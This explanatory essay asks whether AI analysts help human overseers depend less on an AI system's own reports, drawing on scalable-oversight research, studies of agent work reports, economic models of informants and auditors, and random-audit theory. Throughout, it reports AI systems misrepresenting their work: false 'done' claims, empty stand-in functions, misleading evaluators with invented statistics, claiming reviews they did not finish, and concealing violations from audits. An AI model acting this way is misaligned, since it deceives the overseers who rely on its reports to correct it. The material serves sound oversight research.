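# Whether giving overseers their own AI analysts reduces dependence on the overseen system's self-reports

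## The overseer's information problem and the proposed remedy

An AI overseer judges what an AI system has done and decides whether to accept the work, correct it or stop the system. Overseers often have less information than the system about what happened, so they rely on its reports. One remedy, proposed in a group of papers in 2018 and now used by some software teams, is to give overseers an AI analyst, a second AI that examines the first one or its output on their behalf. How much this helps is disputed, because overseers may find the analyst no easier to check than the original system.

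Suppose a manager asks an AI coding agent to rebuild her company's billing software. The agent works overnight and delivers a change of 60,000 lines, with a half-page summary in which it reports that the work is complete and all tests pass. The manager can read the summary but not the 60,000 lines, at least not before the release date. She is the overseer, the person or body that must judge an AI system's work or conduct and can act on that judgment. The agent is the overseen system. Because it ran the commands and saw the errors, it knows relevant things about the work that she does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, puts this first among the problems that AI agents share with human agents, and doubts that monitoring, a conventional remedy, will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

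The half-page summary is a self-report. The term covers anything the overseen system says about its own work, reasons or conduct, including its answers, explanations and the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. A self-report can mislead without containing any invented facts. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests had passed, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user asked for never arrived.

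*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real case far larger than the manager's. Over 11 days in May 2026, copies of Anthropic's Claude model translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. They added more than a million lines of code, at a peak rate of about 1,300 a minute. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, watched the process and read some of the output, but he relied on a large existing test suite and further copies of Claude acting as reviewers for confidence in the whole. When he wanted every part of the program to compile, the agents began replacing functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins.

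### Why the overseer's own judgment is a weak check

The most obvious problem for overseers is the amount of work they have to review. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 12% said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of code repositories in which many agent-written changes received no human review.

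That leaves the manager with the agent's summary and the tests. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. Some of these came alongside real edits and passing checks, so a manager who reruns the tests may confirm the true part of a report and miss the false part. Passing tests are also weak evidence that a change is good. The Decoder reported on a study by the evaluation group METR, using models from 2024 and 2025, in which human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test, some of them because the change did not fix the problem.

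*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on what people catch when they take time to check a model's outputs. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding outputs of the kind people rate highly. The experimenters took two small models, one for questions about a long text and one for programming problems, and had people judge their outputs before and after this training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which of two answers was right, and could see both the text and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

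Training raised the evaluators' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators got worse at their job. Their false-positive rate here is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as right. (For a checker whose task is to flag misconduct, the same term means the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags.)

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgments in error, before and after |
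|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two answers to choose from. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the error rate. The model trained to answer questions supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation. The model trained to write programs produced code that was hard to follow, and its incorrect programs could still pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

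*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026) later reported that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of this finding. The training code cut each story, typically thousands of tokens long, to fewer than 500, so in most cases the model could not have known the answer. The program that assigned rewards was not given the story at all. When the critics fixed these bugs in one experiment, using a newer model, accuracy rose along with reward, but they did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common practice, and that a hurried human cannot check a long article either.

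Before the experiment's training, practised people with a few minutes per item accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs from weak models. The critics seem right that the experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary training does to a model, but their objection hardly affects these "before" figures in the table, which are the more worrying ones for the manager with her 60,000 lines.

### Where the remedy comes from

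Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Three proposals in 2018 developed the idea of using AI for this supervision.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called amplification. A human splits a question too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, several copies of the AI in training answer those, and the human combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. At the start the AI answers at random and the human does all the work, but by the end the human mostly coordinates. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the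 human. The AI learned almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers, though Christiano and colleagues note that the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems this way. Because the helpers are copies of the system in training, amplification gives the overseer more capacity but not an independent opinion.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which is closer to the manager's situation. In plain reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. This fails once the user cannot evaluate the behaviour. In the recursive version, the user first trains a simpler agent to help with evaluation, uses it to train a more capable agent, and repeats. The paper's example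 is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters. Each of these tasks is narrower than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant for it with plain reward modelling. The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the novel that matters, because the AI may do anything with those that nobody assesses.

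Debate, the third proposal, has two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who gives the verdict.

### Four jobs for an analyst

An analyst can work as a critic and look for faults in the work itself, as the reviewers in the Bun rewrite did. Each saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One found a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code passed a block of memory to a library to close later, but the language would free that block immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time.

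A fact-checker compares each claim in the self-report with the records. Yang and colleagues built one on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of common ways agents' reports go wrong. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scroll, but the fact-checker found that the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. Judged against human annotations, the fact-checker caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, so performance evidently depends a lot on how the overseer briefs the analyst.

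Debaters, the third kind, argue for and against an answer before a judge who doesn't need to know the subject. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker hopes that debate will leave human judges well calibrated, so that they know when to be unsure and avoid serious mistakes.

An investigator has the broadest task. It starts from a question about conduct (did the agent tamper with the tests, and if so how often?) and decides for itself whether to look in the files, test the system's behaviour further, or read the transcripts, which record each run's written reasoning, actions and results. There can be a lot of material. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face involved roughly 1,300 transcripts.

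### A second source, or the same problem again

Those who expect much of analysts assume, as Leike and colleagues state explicitly, that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once, but a proposed trip can be checked quickly. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail when a system gives only a yes-or-no answer, but think it holds if the system must also explain its answer. If checking is easier, an analyst no cleverer than the billing agent can still find the agent's mistakes and give the manager information that the agent did not write. *The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this reasoning furthest. It argues that human review of agent-written code offers no genuine assurance, so an independent agent should review the code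 and call in a human only when it is uncertain or the change is especially risky.

Some early evidence points the same way. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. However, they could question only the unreliable model and had no second model to check it against.

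Sceptics can accept that checking work is easier than doing it and still ask who checks the analyst. The manager could not read the 60,000 lines, so she cannot tell whether the analyst read them either, and she now has two reports she cannot verify. Smyth and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice. They gave twelve current models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the model failed to cover at least one file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. The jobs were deliberately demanding, so the rates should not be generalized to every review, but the AI reviewers'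 own self-reports were unreliable in these tests.

Leike and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. They left open whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train, and they expected the user to do a shrinking share of the evaluation as the chain of assistants grows.

The two sides are partly talking about different outputs of the same analyst. When a reviewer points to a line that frees memory twice, a competent programmer can confirm it in minutes, so it matters little whether anyone trusts the reviewer. When the reviewer finds nothing, the overseer has only the reviewer's claim that it looked. She may still be able to check that claim, since Smyth and colleagues found the untouched files by mechanically comparing the reviewers' transcripts with the files themselves, which is much less work than repeating the review.

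Whether an analyst reduces the overseer's dependence on self-reports depends on the analyst and how the overseer uses it. An analyst with access to the billing agent's code and records can contradict the agent's summary, but with the summary alone it can do little more than rephrase it. It also matters whether the analyst's errors and aims are independent of the overseen system's. The reviewers of the Bun rewrite, for example, were the same model as the writer and may share its blind spots. Ability matters too, because the overseer may have to use an analyst weaker than the system it examines. Finally, the manager may test the analyst's findings or simply approve whatever it approves, including work she would have rejected on her own.

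## What it means to depend less on a self-report

Suppose the 60,000 lines, the logs and the test results were the same, but the billing agent had written in its summary that it could not get refunds to work, rather than that everything was finished. The manager's verdict depended on the summary if this change would make her block a release she would otherwise have approved, but not if her decision would have been the same.

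An overseer's dependence on a self-report is how much her verdict changes when the system's account of the facts changes but the facts don't. The verdict can be treated as a probability. If the manager would put the chance of a serious flaw at 20% after the first summary and 90% after the second, her dependence is 70 percentage points. This definition does not come from the literature, though the literature contains related ones. Some dependence is desirable, because an agent that admits to broken refunds has given the manager information she should use. Dependence becomes a problem when the account is false and nothing else corrects it.

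Most research on people who take advice from AI measures something other than dependence on a self-report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They point out that counting how often people agree with an AI does not show whether its advice influenced them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own answer differs from it. This definition suits a doctor reading a scan, but not the manager, who has no opinion of her own about the 60,000 lines before someone reports on them.

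*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) contains the closest existing measure. An AI argues for the true answer to a question and then for the false one, and each time the judge assigns a probability to the answer the AI is defending. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, and it measures how strongly an oversight method rewards the AI for telling the truth. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The same two numbers also show how much the judge depends on the AI's word. When the AI lies, the judge's belief in the true answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4 (1 − 0.6), or 40 percentage points.

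Two judges can have the same score but differ in how much they depend on the AI. A judge who believes whatever the AI argues scores zero, and so does a judge who ignores the AI and always answers 50%, but dependence is 100 points for the first and zero for the second.

### Two paths to the verdict

A manager can depend on the system's summary directly, by reading and believing it, or indirectly, by believing an analyst who has read and believed it. In principle, she could separate the two effects by changing only her copy of the summary or only the analyst's. A manager who never opens the summary doesn't depend on it directly, but she may still depend on it heavily through the analyst.

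In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring the direct path. They had language models explain their answers in nine styles, combining three levels of stated certainty with three lengths, and asked 179 people to estimate the chance that each answer was right. More certain wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a bare statement of certainty, compared with 50% for guessing. The models are old, but the experiment studied the people, most of whom lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves.

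Evidence on the indirect path is more mixed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told customers a refund had gone through when the database held no record of it. Five AI judges read the conversations and tried to tell these false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three judges rated runs with confident closing language as considerably more complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened.

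Those runs differed in more than their wording, so the test in which Advani deleted the closing message is more informative. Four of the five judges then did only a little better (the best went from 0.576 to 0.640), and the fifth did slightly worse. The agent's closing claim can therefore explain only part of the judges' failure.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment with newer judges. For 2,100 combinations of coding agent and software issue, each judge assessed the code change three times in random order, once alone, once with the agent's own final message, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed code changes that the judges accepted by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points for the three judges. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero. This counts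 against a large indirect path, at least when the judge can see the code change. Li used only messages that the agents had really written and never replaced "fixed" with "not fixed", so the experiment falls short of the full thought experiment.

Judges with their own tools can still be swayed by other people's conclusions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges the full record of an agent's run and let them run code and query databases. They then falsely told the judges, in a single sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had previously got right. It came from a supposed reviewer, so this is not direct evidence about self-reports, but it still had roughly half its effect when the experimenters inserted it partway through the record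 as one of the agent's own messages.

### A worked example

Take 10,000 outputs, of which a fifth, or 2,000, are flawed. The system calls all 8,000 sound outputs sound. It also calls 90% of the flawed ones sound, which makes 1,800, and admits the flaw in the other 200. The manager therefore sees "sound" on 9,800 outputs, and the chance that one of them is flawed is:

1,800 ÷ 9,800 = 18.4%

She started at 20%, so the system's "sound" has told her almost nothing.

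Now add an analyst that misses 30% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs. Suppose it judges independently, meaning that its mistakes have nothing to do with what the system reported. Of the 1,800 flawed outputs that the system called sound, the analyst passes 540. Of the 8,000 sound ones, it passes 7,200. When both call an output sound, the chance of a flaw is:

540 ÷ (540 + 7,200) = 7.0%

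Next, suppose the analyst examines the work only one time in five and otherwise repeats the system's account. Among the 1,800 flawed outputs, it repeats "sound" for 1,440, examines 360 and misses 108 of those, so it passes 1,548. Among the 8,000 sound outputs, it repeats "sound" for 6,400, examines 1,600 and passes 1,440 of those, which makes 7,840. The chance of a flaw is now:

1,548 ÷ (1,548 + 7,840) = 16.5%

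The manager can't tell the two analysts apart, because both return the same word. If she mistakes the echoing analyst for an independent one, she still believes the figure is 7.0%. If she released every output that passed, she would expect about 655 flawed ones and get 1,548. If the analyst repeated the system's account every time, it would add no information. The true figure would stay at 18.4%, where it was before she hired the analyst, but she would still believe it was 7.0%.

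An analyst's verdict of "sound" is informative to the extent that the analyst passes sound work more often than flawed work. The independent analyst passes 90% of sound outputs and 30% of these flawed ones, a ratio of three to one. The echoing analyst passes 98% and 86%, which are nearly the same. Independence alone does not help, since an analyst that tossed a coin would be independent but worthless. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes this point in general form against a published proof that agreement among more independent experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that the less independent group is no more likely to agree on truths, so all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods. A dependent opinion can still add something to the one it follows. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that it cannot, and even the echoing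 analyst here lowers the risk by two points.

Disagreement is a different matter. The echoing analyst contradicts the system only when it has examined the work itself, so its flags are as good as the independent analyst's: 61.2% of them point to a real flaw in both cases. There are just far fewer of them, 412 instead of 2,060. A manager who knew the analyst's error rates could notice this. She would expect an independent analyst to agree with the system's "sound" 79% of the time, and this one agrees 96% of the time. (Studies that measure how far two models' errors correlate look for this kind of excess agreement.)

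When the system calls a flawed output sound, we can measure the manager's dependence on that report by how much an admission would have raised her probability that the output is flawed. In this example the system never calls a sound output flawed, so an admission would have made her certain. Without an analyst, her probability would have risen from 18.4% to 100%. With an independent analyst, it would have risen to 100% from an average of 44.9%, because she is at 7.0% in the 30% of cases where the analyst misses the flaw and at 61.2% in the rest.

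| Analyst | Average belief in a flaw after a false "sound" | Dependence on the system's word (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| Independent | 44.9% | 55.1 |
| Echoing, and the manager knows it | 22.7% | 77.3 |
| Echoing, and she thinks it independent | 14.6% | 85.4 |

The manager in the last row depends on the system more than she did with no analyst. Even if she refused to read the system's summary, it would still influence her through the echoing analyst, which passes this flawed output 86% of the time if the system reports that it is sound and 6% of the time if the system reports the flaw. The independent analyst passes it 30% of the time in both cases.

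### Testimony and evidence

The analyst in the example gives only testimony, a verdict that the manager has to trust. Evidence here means something she can check without trusting whoever supplied it, such as a quotation she can look up, a test she can run and watch fail, or an input that makes the billing software charge a customer twice. If the double charge appears when she enters the input herself, the evidence is sound wherever the analyst got the idea, even if it was an echo.

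An AI analyst can gather plenty of evidence and still give the overseer only a verdict to take on trust. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the more active kind of AI judge as one that builds its verdict from explicit checks and uses their results, but the overseer may see none of this. In one of the runs that Brown and colleagues describe, a judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and then judged the run a failure because the planted sentence attributed a failure verdict to an expert. For the two Claude models they tested, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the wrongly overturned verdicts followed this pattern. The row count would have been more useful to an overseer than the verdict, which is one reason some designs show people only the evidence.

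Wright makes a related distinction between two ways an expert can come to agree with a colleague. The expert may accept a claim because the colleague asserts it, or may weigh the colleague's reasons and find them convincing. Their opinions are statistically linked in both cases, but only in the first has the expert stopped judging the claim. Similarly, an analyst that reads the system's summary may test the claims in it rather than repeat them.

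Testimony is harder to tell from evidence in some cases. Suppose the manager can't follow a mathematical proof, but it is written in a formal language so that a small program can check every step. If she runs the program and it accepts the proof, she has evidence, because nothing the system tells her can change the result. She does depend on the checking program, but it existed beforehand and is short enough for specialists to inspect. But if an AI translated "no customer pays twice" into the formal language, the translation may be wrong even if the proof is valid. She has only testimony that the translation is right unless she or someone she trusts can read the formal statement.

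A genuine quotation can mislead too. Suppose the analyst quotes a log entry in which the refund test passes. The manager finds the entry, but a later one records that the same test failed. Selective quotation was one of the habits Wen and colleagues saw in their trained model. The quotation is evidence that the test passed once, but the manager has only the analyst's word that nothing else in the log matters. A single genuine quotation can establish that a fault exists, but not that the rest of the log is clean.

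The third awkward case is an explanation that is correct, complete and 300 pages long. A colleague with a free month could check every step, but the manager has until Friday, so she must take it on trust, as testimony. It may be worse than a bare verdict, because people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues grew more confident as explanations got longer without judging them any better. She could recover some evidence by choosing pages at random and having a programmer check them. Whether an explanation counts as evidence therefore depends on the overseer's skill and time as well as on the material.

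### Three outcomes that people confuse

An AI analyst might make the overseer's verdicts more accurate, make her less dependent on the overseen system, or make her less dependent on AI altogether. In the last case, her verdicts would change less if everything any AI told her changed, including what the analyst told her. Each of these effects can occur without the others.

An overseer can become more accurate without depending less on the AI's self-report. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right equally often without checking anything. The manager could likewise become more accurate by switching to a better coding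 agent and approving whatever it reports.

This possibility weakens some of the early evidence for AI assistance. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Anthropic's encouraging 2022 experiment with an unreliable assistant. They found that participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly. They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't, which would raise accuracy without anyone noticing a mistake by the assistant.

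Dependence on the system can also fall with little or no gain in accuracy. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer hard questions with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time, and showed half of them AI-written arguments for both answers first. Those people moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% to about 74%, compared with 83% for the others. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the arguments had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. On average, the participants did worse than the model alone, and they still got nearly all their information from AI.

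The judges that Li tested are a starker case. Seeing the agent's message hardly affected them. In the main part of the study, where they didn't see it, they accepted between 37% and 61% of the code changes that failed their tests. Some of those tests may have been too strict, but correcting for that lowered the figures by only a few percentage points. An overseer who used one of these judges would depend very little on the agent's message, but would rely heavily on an unreliable analyst.

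Using an AI judge instead of a self-report sometimes mostly replaces one kind of error with another. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edited a website and judged its own edits, accepting every one that made the results worse. A stronger AI judge accepted only 40% of the harmful edits but also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. The trial was tiny, with the judge accepting three edits in all. The judge probably made these errors because it had access to the page and the changes but not to how visitors had responded.

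An overseer can depend less on AI overall while depending more on the overseen system. In the worked example, the manager with an independent analyst may estimate the chance of a flaw at anywhere from 7.0%, when both AIs report that the output is sound, to 100%, when the system reports a flaw, a range of 93 percentage points. If she stops using the analyst, the range shrinks to about 82 points, so AI as a whole has less influence on her estimate. But her dependence on the system's report about a flawed output rises from 55 points to 82, and she loses the analyst's help in catching flaws.

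A failing test that the manager runs herself can improve all three. It corrects her verdict, and once she has seen the test fail, neither the agent's assurances nor the analyst's opinion should change her mind much. But she needed the analyst to find the test. If the analyst had missed the fault or failed to report it, she would still be relying on the half-page summary.

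## What economics says about hiring a second informant

An analyst may fail to report a fault because it missed it or because it had some reason to leave it out. Economists have studied the second possibility since the early 1980s, using models of a decision-maker who relies on better-informed people who want a different decision than she does. The informants in these models make no careless mistakes and say whatever brings her decision closest to the one they want, and she knows this.

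### What one biased expert can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a single informant. A sender who knows the facts sends a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check what it says.

Suppose only the coding agent knows what share of the billing software is ready for release, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The manager wants to release exactly the share that is ready, while the agent wants her to release 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the share she releases and the share they wanted.

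If the manager believed whatever number the agent gave her, the agent would add 0.1 to the true share. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would add 0.2. No exact figure is credible, but a vaguer report can be. Suppose the agent can say only "low", for anything below 0.3, or "high", for anything above. The manager then releases the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the true share is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers that she release 0.15, and above 0.3 it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

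Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only the interval that contains the truth. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the receiver can learn. In the example, a bias of 0.01 would allow up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the manager learns nothing and releases half the software whatever the agent says.

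The manager's average squared error is 0.083 with no report, 0.031 with the two-word report, and 0.01 if she lets the agent decide how much to release. A manager who is sure that the agent's bias is small may therefore do better to delegate the decision than to make it herself using the agent's report, but only if she is right about the bias.

### Adding a second expert

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to this set-up. Both experts know the truth, and the second speaks after hearing the first. If they are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better for the decision-maker than consulting only the less biased one, because the second expert has no reason to correct an exaggeration that suits it too. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed. One round of advice still never reveals the whole truth, but letting the experts rebut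 each other can sometimes do so.

A second expert with the same bias as the first can be useful if neither sees the other's report before giving its own, provided the two don't exaggerate together. Suppose both want the manager to choose a number that is 0.1 too high, and the manager acts on the lower of their two reports. Neither gains by exaggerating alone, because the manager would still act on the other's honest report.

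All of this assumes that informants can say anything. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts such models with those in which informants can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) used a model of this second kind in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* to study when a decision-maker will decide as she would have with all the facts.

One informant can be enough if the manager knows what it might be withholding. Suppose she knows that the agent ran ten sets of tests and cannot forge the results. If it shows her eight, she assumes that the other two failed. Her assumption is correct, because the agent would have shown her any set that passed rather than let her assume it had failed.

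This fails if she doesn't know that there were ten sets. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between informants can make up for such ignorance. Even a manager who takes the evidence at face value will decide correctly if, whenever she is about to decide wrongly, some informant prefers the right decision and can prove the missing facts. Two informants who want opposite answers to a yes-or-no question meet this condition, but two that both want the release to go ahead do not. The result also requires the informants to have the facts. The AI reviewers that Smyth and colleagues tested often left some files unopened, and giving them opposing interests would not let them produce evidence they had not seen.

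### Paying for each side of the case

In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole asked whether it is cheaper to pay one neutral investigator or two partisans to find evidence. In their model, evidence may exist for either of two opposed causes. If the decision-maker sees evidence for both or for neither, she keeps the status quo. She can tie the investigators' pay to her decision, but not directly to what they find.

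Suppose a search for evidence on either side of a decision succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator earns a bonus when his findings move the decision away from the status quo. If he searches on one side, he earns it 40% of the time. If he searches on both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which is 48% of the time. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because its findings sometimes cancel those of the first. An advocate who earns a bonus only when her own side wins raises her chance from zero to 24% by searching, assuming the other side is also searched.

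The neutral investigator therefore needs a bonus three times as large as an advocate's before he will search on both sides. On average he costs three times as much as the two advocates together. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus for changing the decision would persuade him to search on the second side.

The argument is weaker for AI analysts, because the developer who trains one can reward it directly for each fault that a test confirms. That gives a single investigator good reason to keep looking. Advocates also hide evidence against their own side, so the manager needs one on each side, and the two must be about equally able. AI debate relies on a similar contest, though its designers can simply assign each model a side.

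### A supervisor whom the agent can bribe

The models so far leave out deals between the checker and the checked. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) studies a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of something the agent wants to keep quiet, such as how easy the job is. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it, and the agent can pay him to do so.

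The principal can prevent a bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to suppress it. This costs her money, so a corruptible supervisor is worth less to her than an honest one, but he may still be worth hiring.

A stripped-down version gives the condition. Let *p* be the chance that the supervisor finds proof, *L* the loss that the proof prevents, *B* the most the agent would pay to hide it, and *w* the supervisor's basic wage. Hiring him pays if:

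*p* × (*L* − *B*) > *w*

With a 30% chance of proof, a preventable loss of $100,000 and a maximum bribe of $40,000 that the principal must match, the supervisor is worth hiring for a wage of up to $18,000. An honest supervisor would be worth up to $30,000. If secret payments are risky and half the value of a bribe is lost, the principal has to match only $20,000, and the corruptible supervisor is worth up to $24,000. Anything that makes deals between the supervisor and the agent harder therefore saves the principal money. If the agent would pay more for silence than the proof is worth to the principal, rewarding the supervisor for reporting it would cost her more than it saves.

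### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a checker's terms of employment affect its reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits by certified outside firms, and each plant usually chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions.

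The experiment changed four things for those plants. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'.

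The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the other plants to check how the usual system was working. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the samples, so some had probably not taken them.

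Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at their other plants. The new system therefore probably did not just attract more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, however, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others, since a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take money from the plant. Some misreporting also continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings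 still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

The regulator could send a second team to measure the same chimney, but many overseers of AI can't repeat a measurement this way. They can instead change something at random and see whether the monitor reports the change, an idea that Duflo and colleagues attribute to Rahman (2012). The manager could have a programmer plant 20 faults in a copy of the billing code and count how many the analyst finds.

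### Random audits of agents that can conceal

Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who misreported what they could have measured. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (October 2026), the economists Gans and Holden consider an agent that can interfere with the evidence. The agent chooses an authorised or unauthorised action and, if the action is unauthorised, how much to conceal. The company running the agent sets the penalties and commits to choosing the evaluator by lottery.

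The standard economic theory of enforcement holds that misconduct stops when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large enough penalty allows inspections to be rare. People have limited wealth, which limits the penalties they can pay. A company that writes an AI agent's training objective can make the penalty as large as it likes. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits then deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

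- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot find out before acting whether an audit is coming.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

An example with invented numbers shows why the conditions matter. An agent gains 1 from a violation and 0 from behaving. An audit catches an open violation 90% of the time. Concealing the violation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.4 and cuts the chance of detection to 10%. At first, the only penalty for being caught is losing the gain of 1.

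| Share of runs audited | Payoff if open | Payoff if concealed | What pays best | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.58 | Open violation | 18% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.56 | Open violation | 36% |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.54 | Concealed violation | 6% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Concealed violation | 10% |

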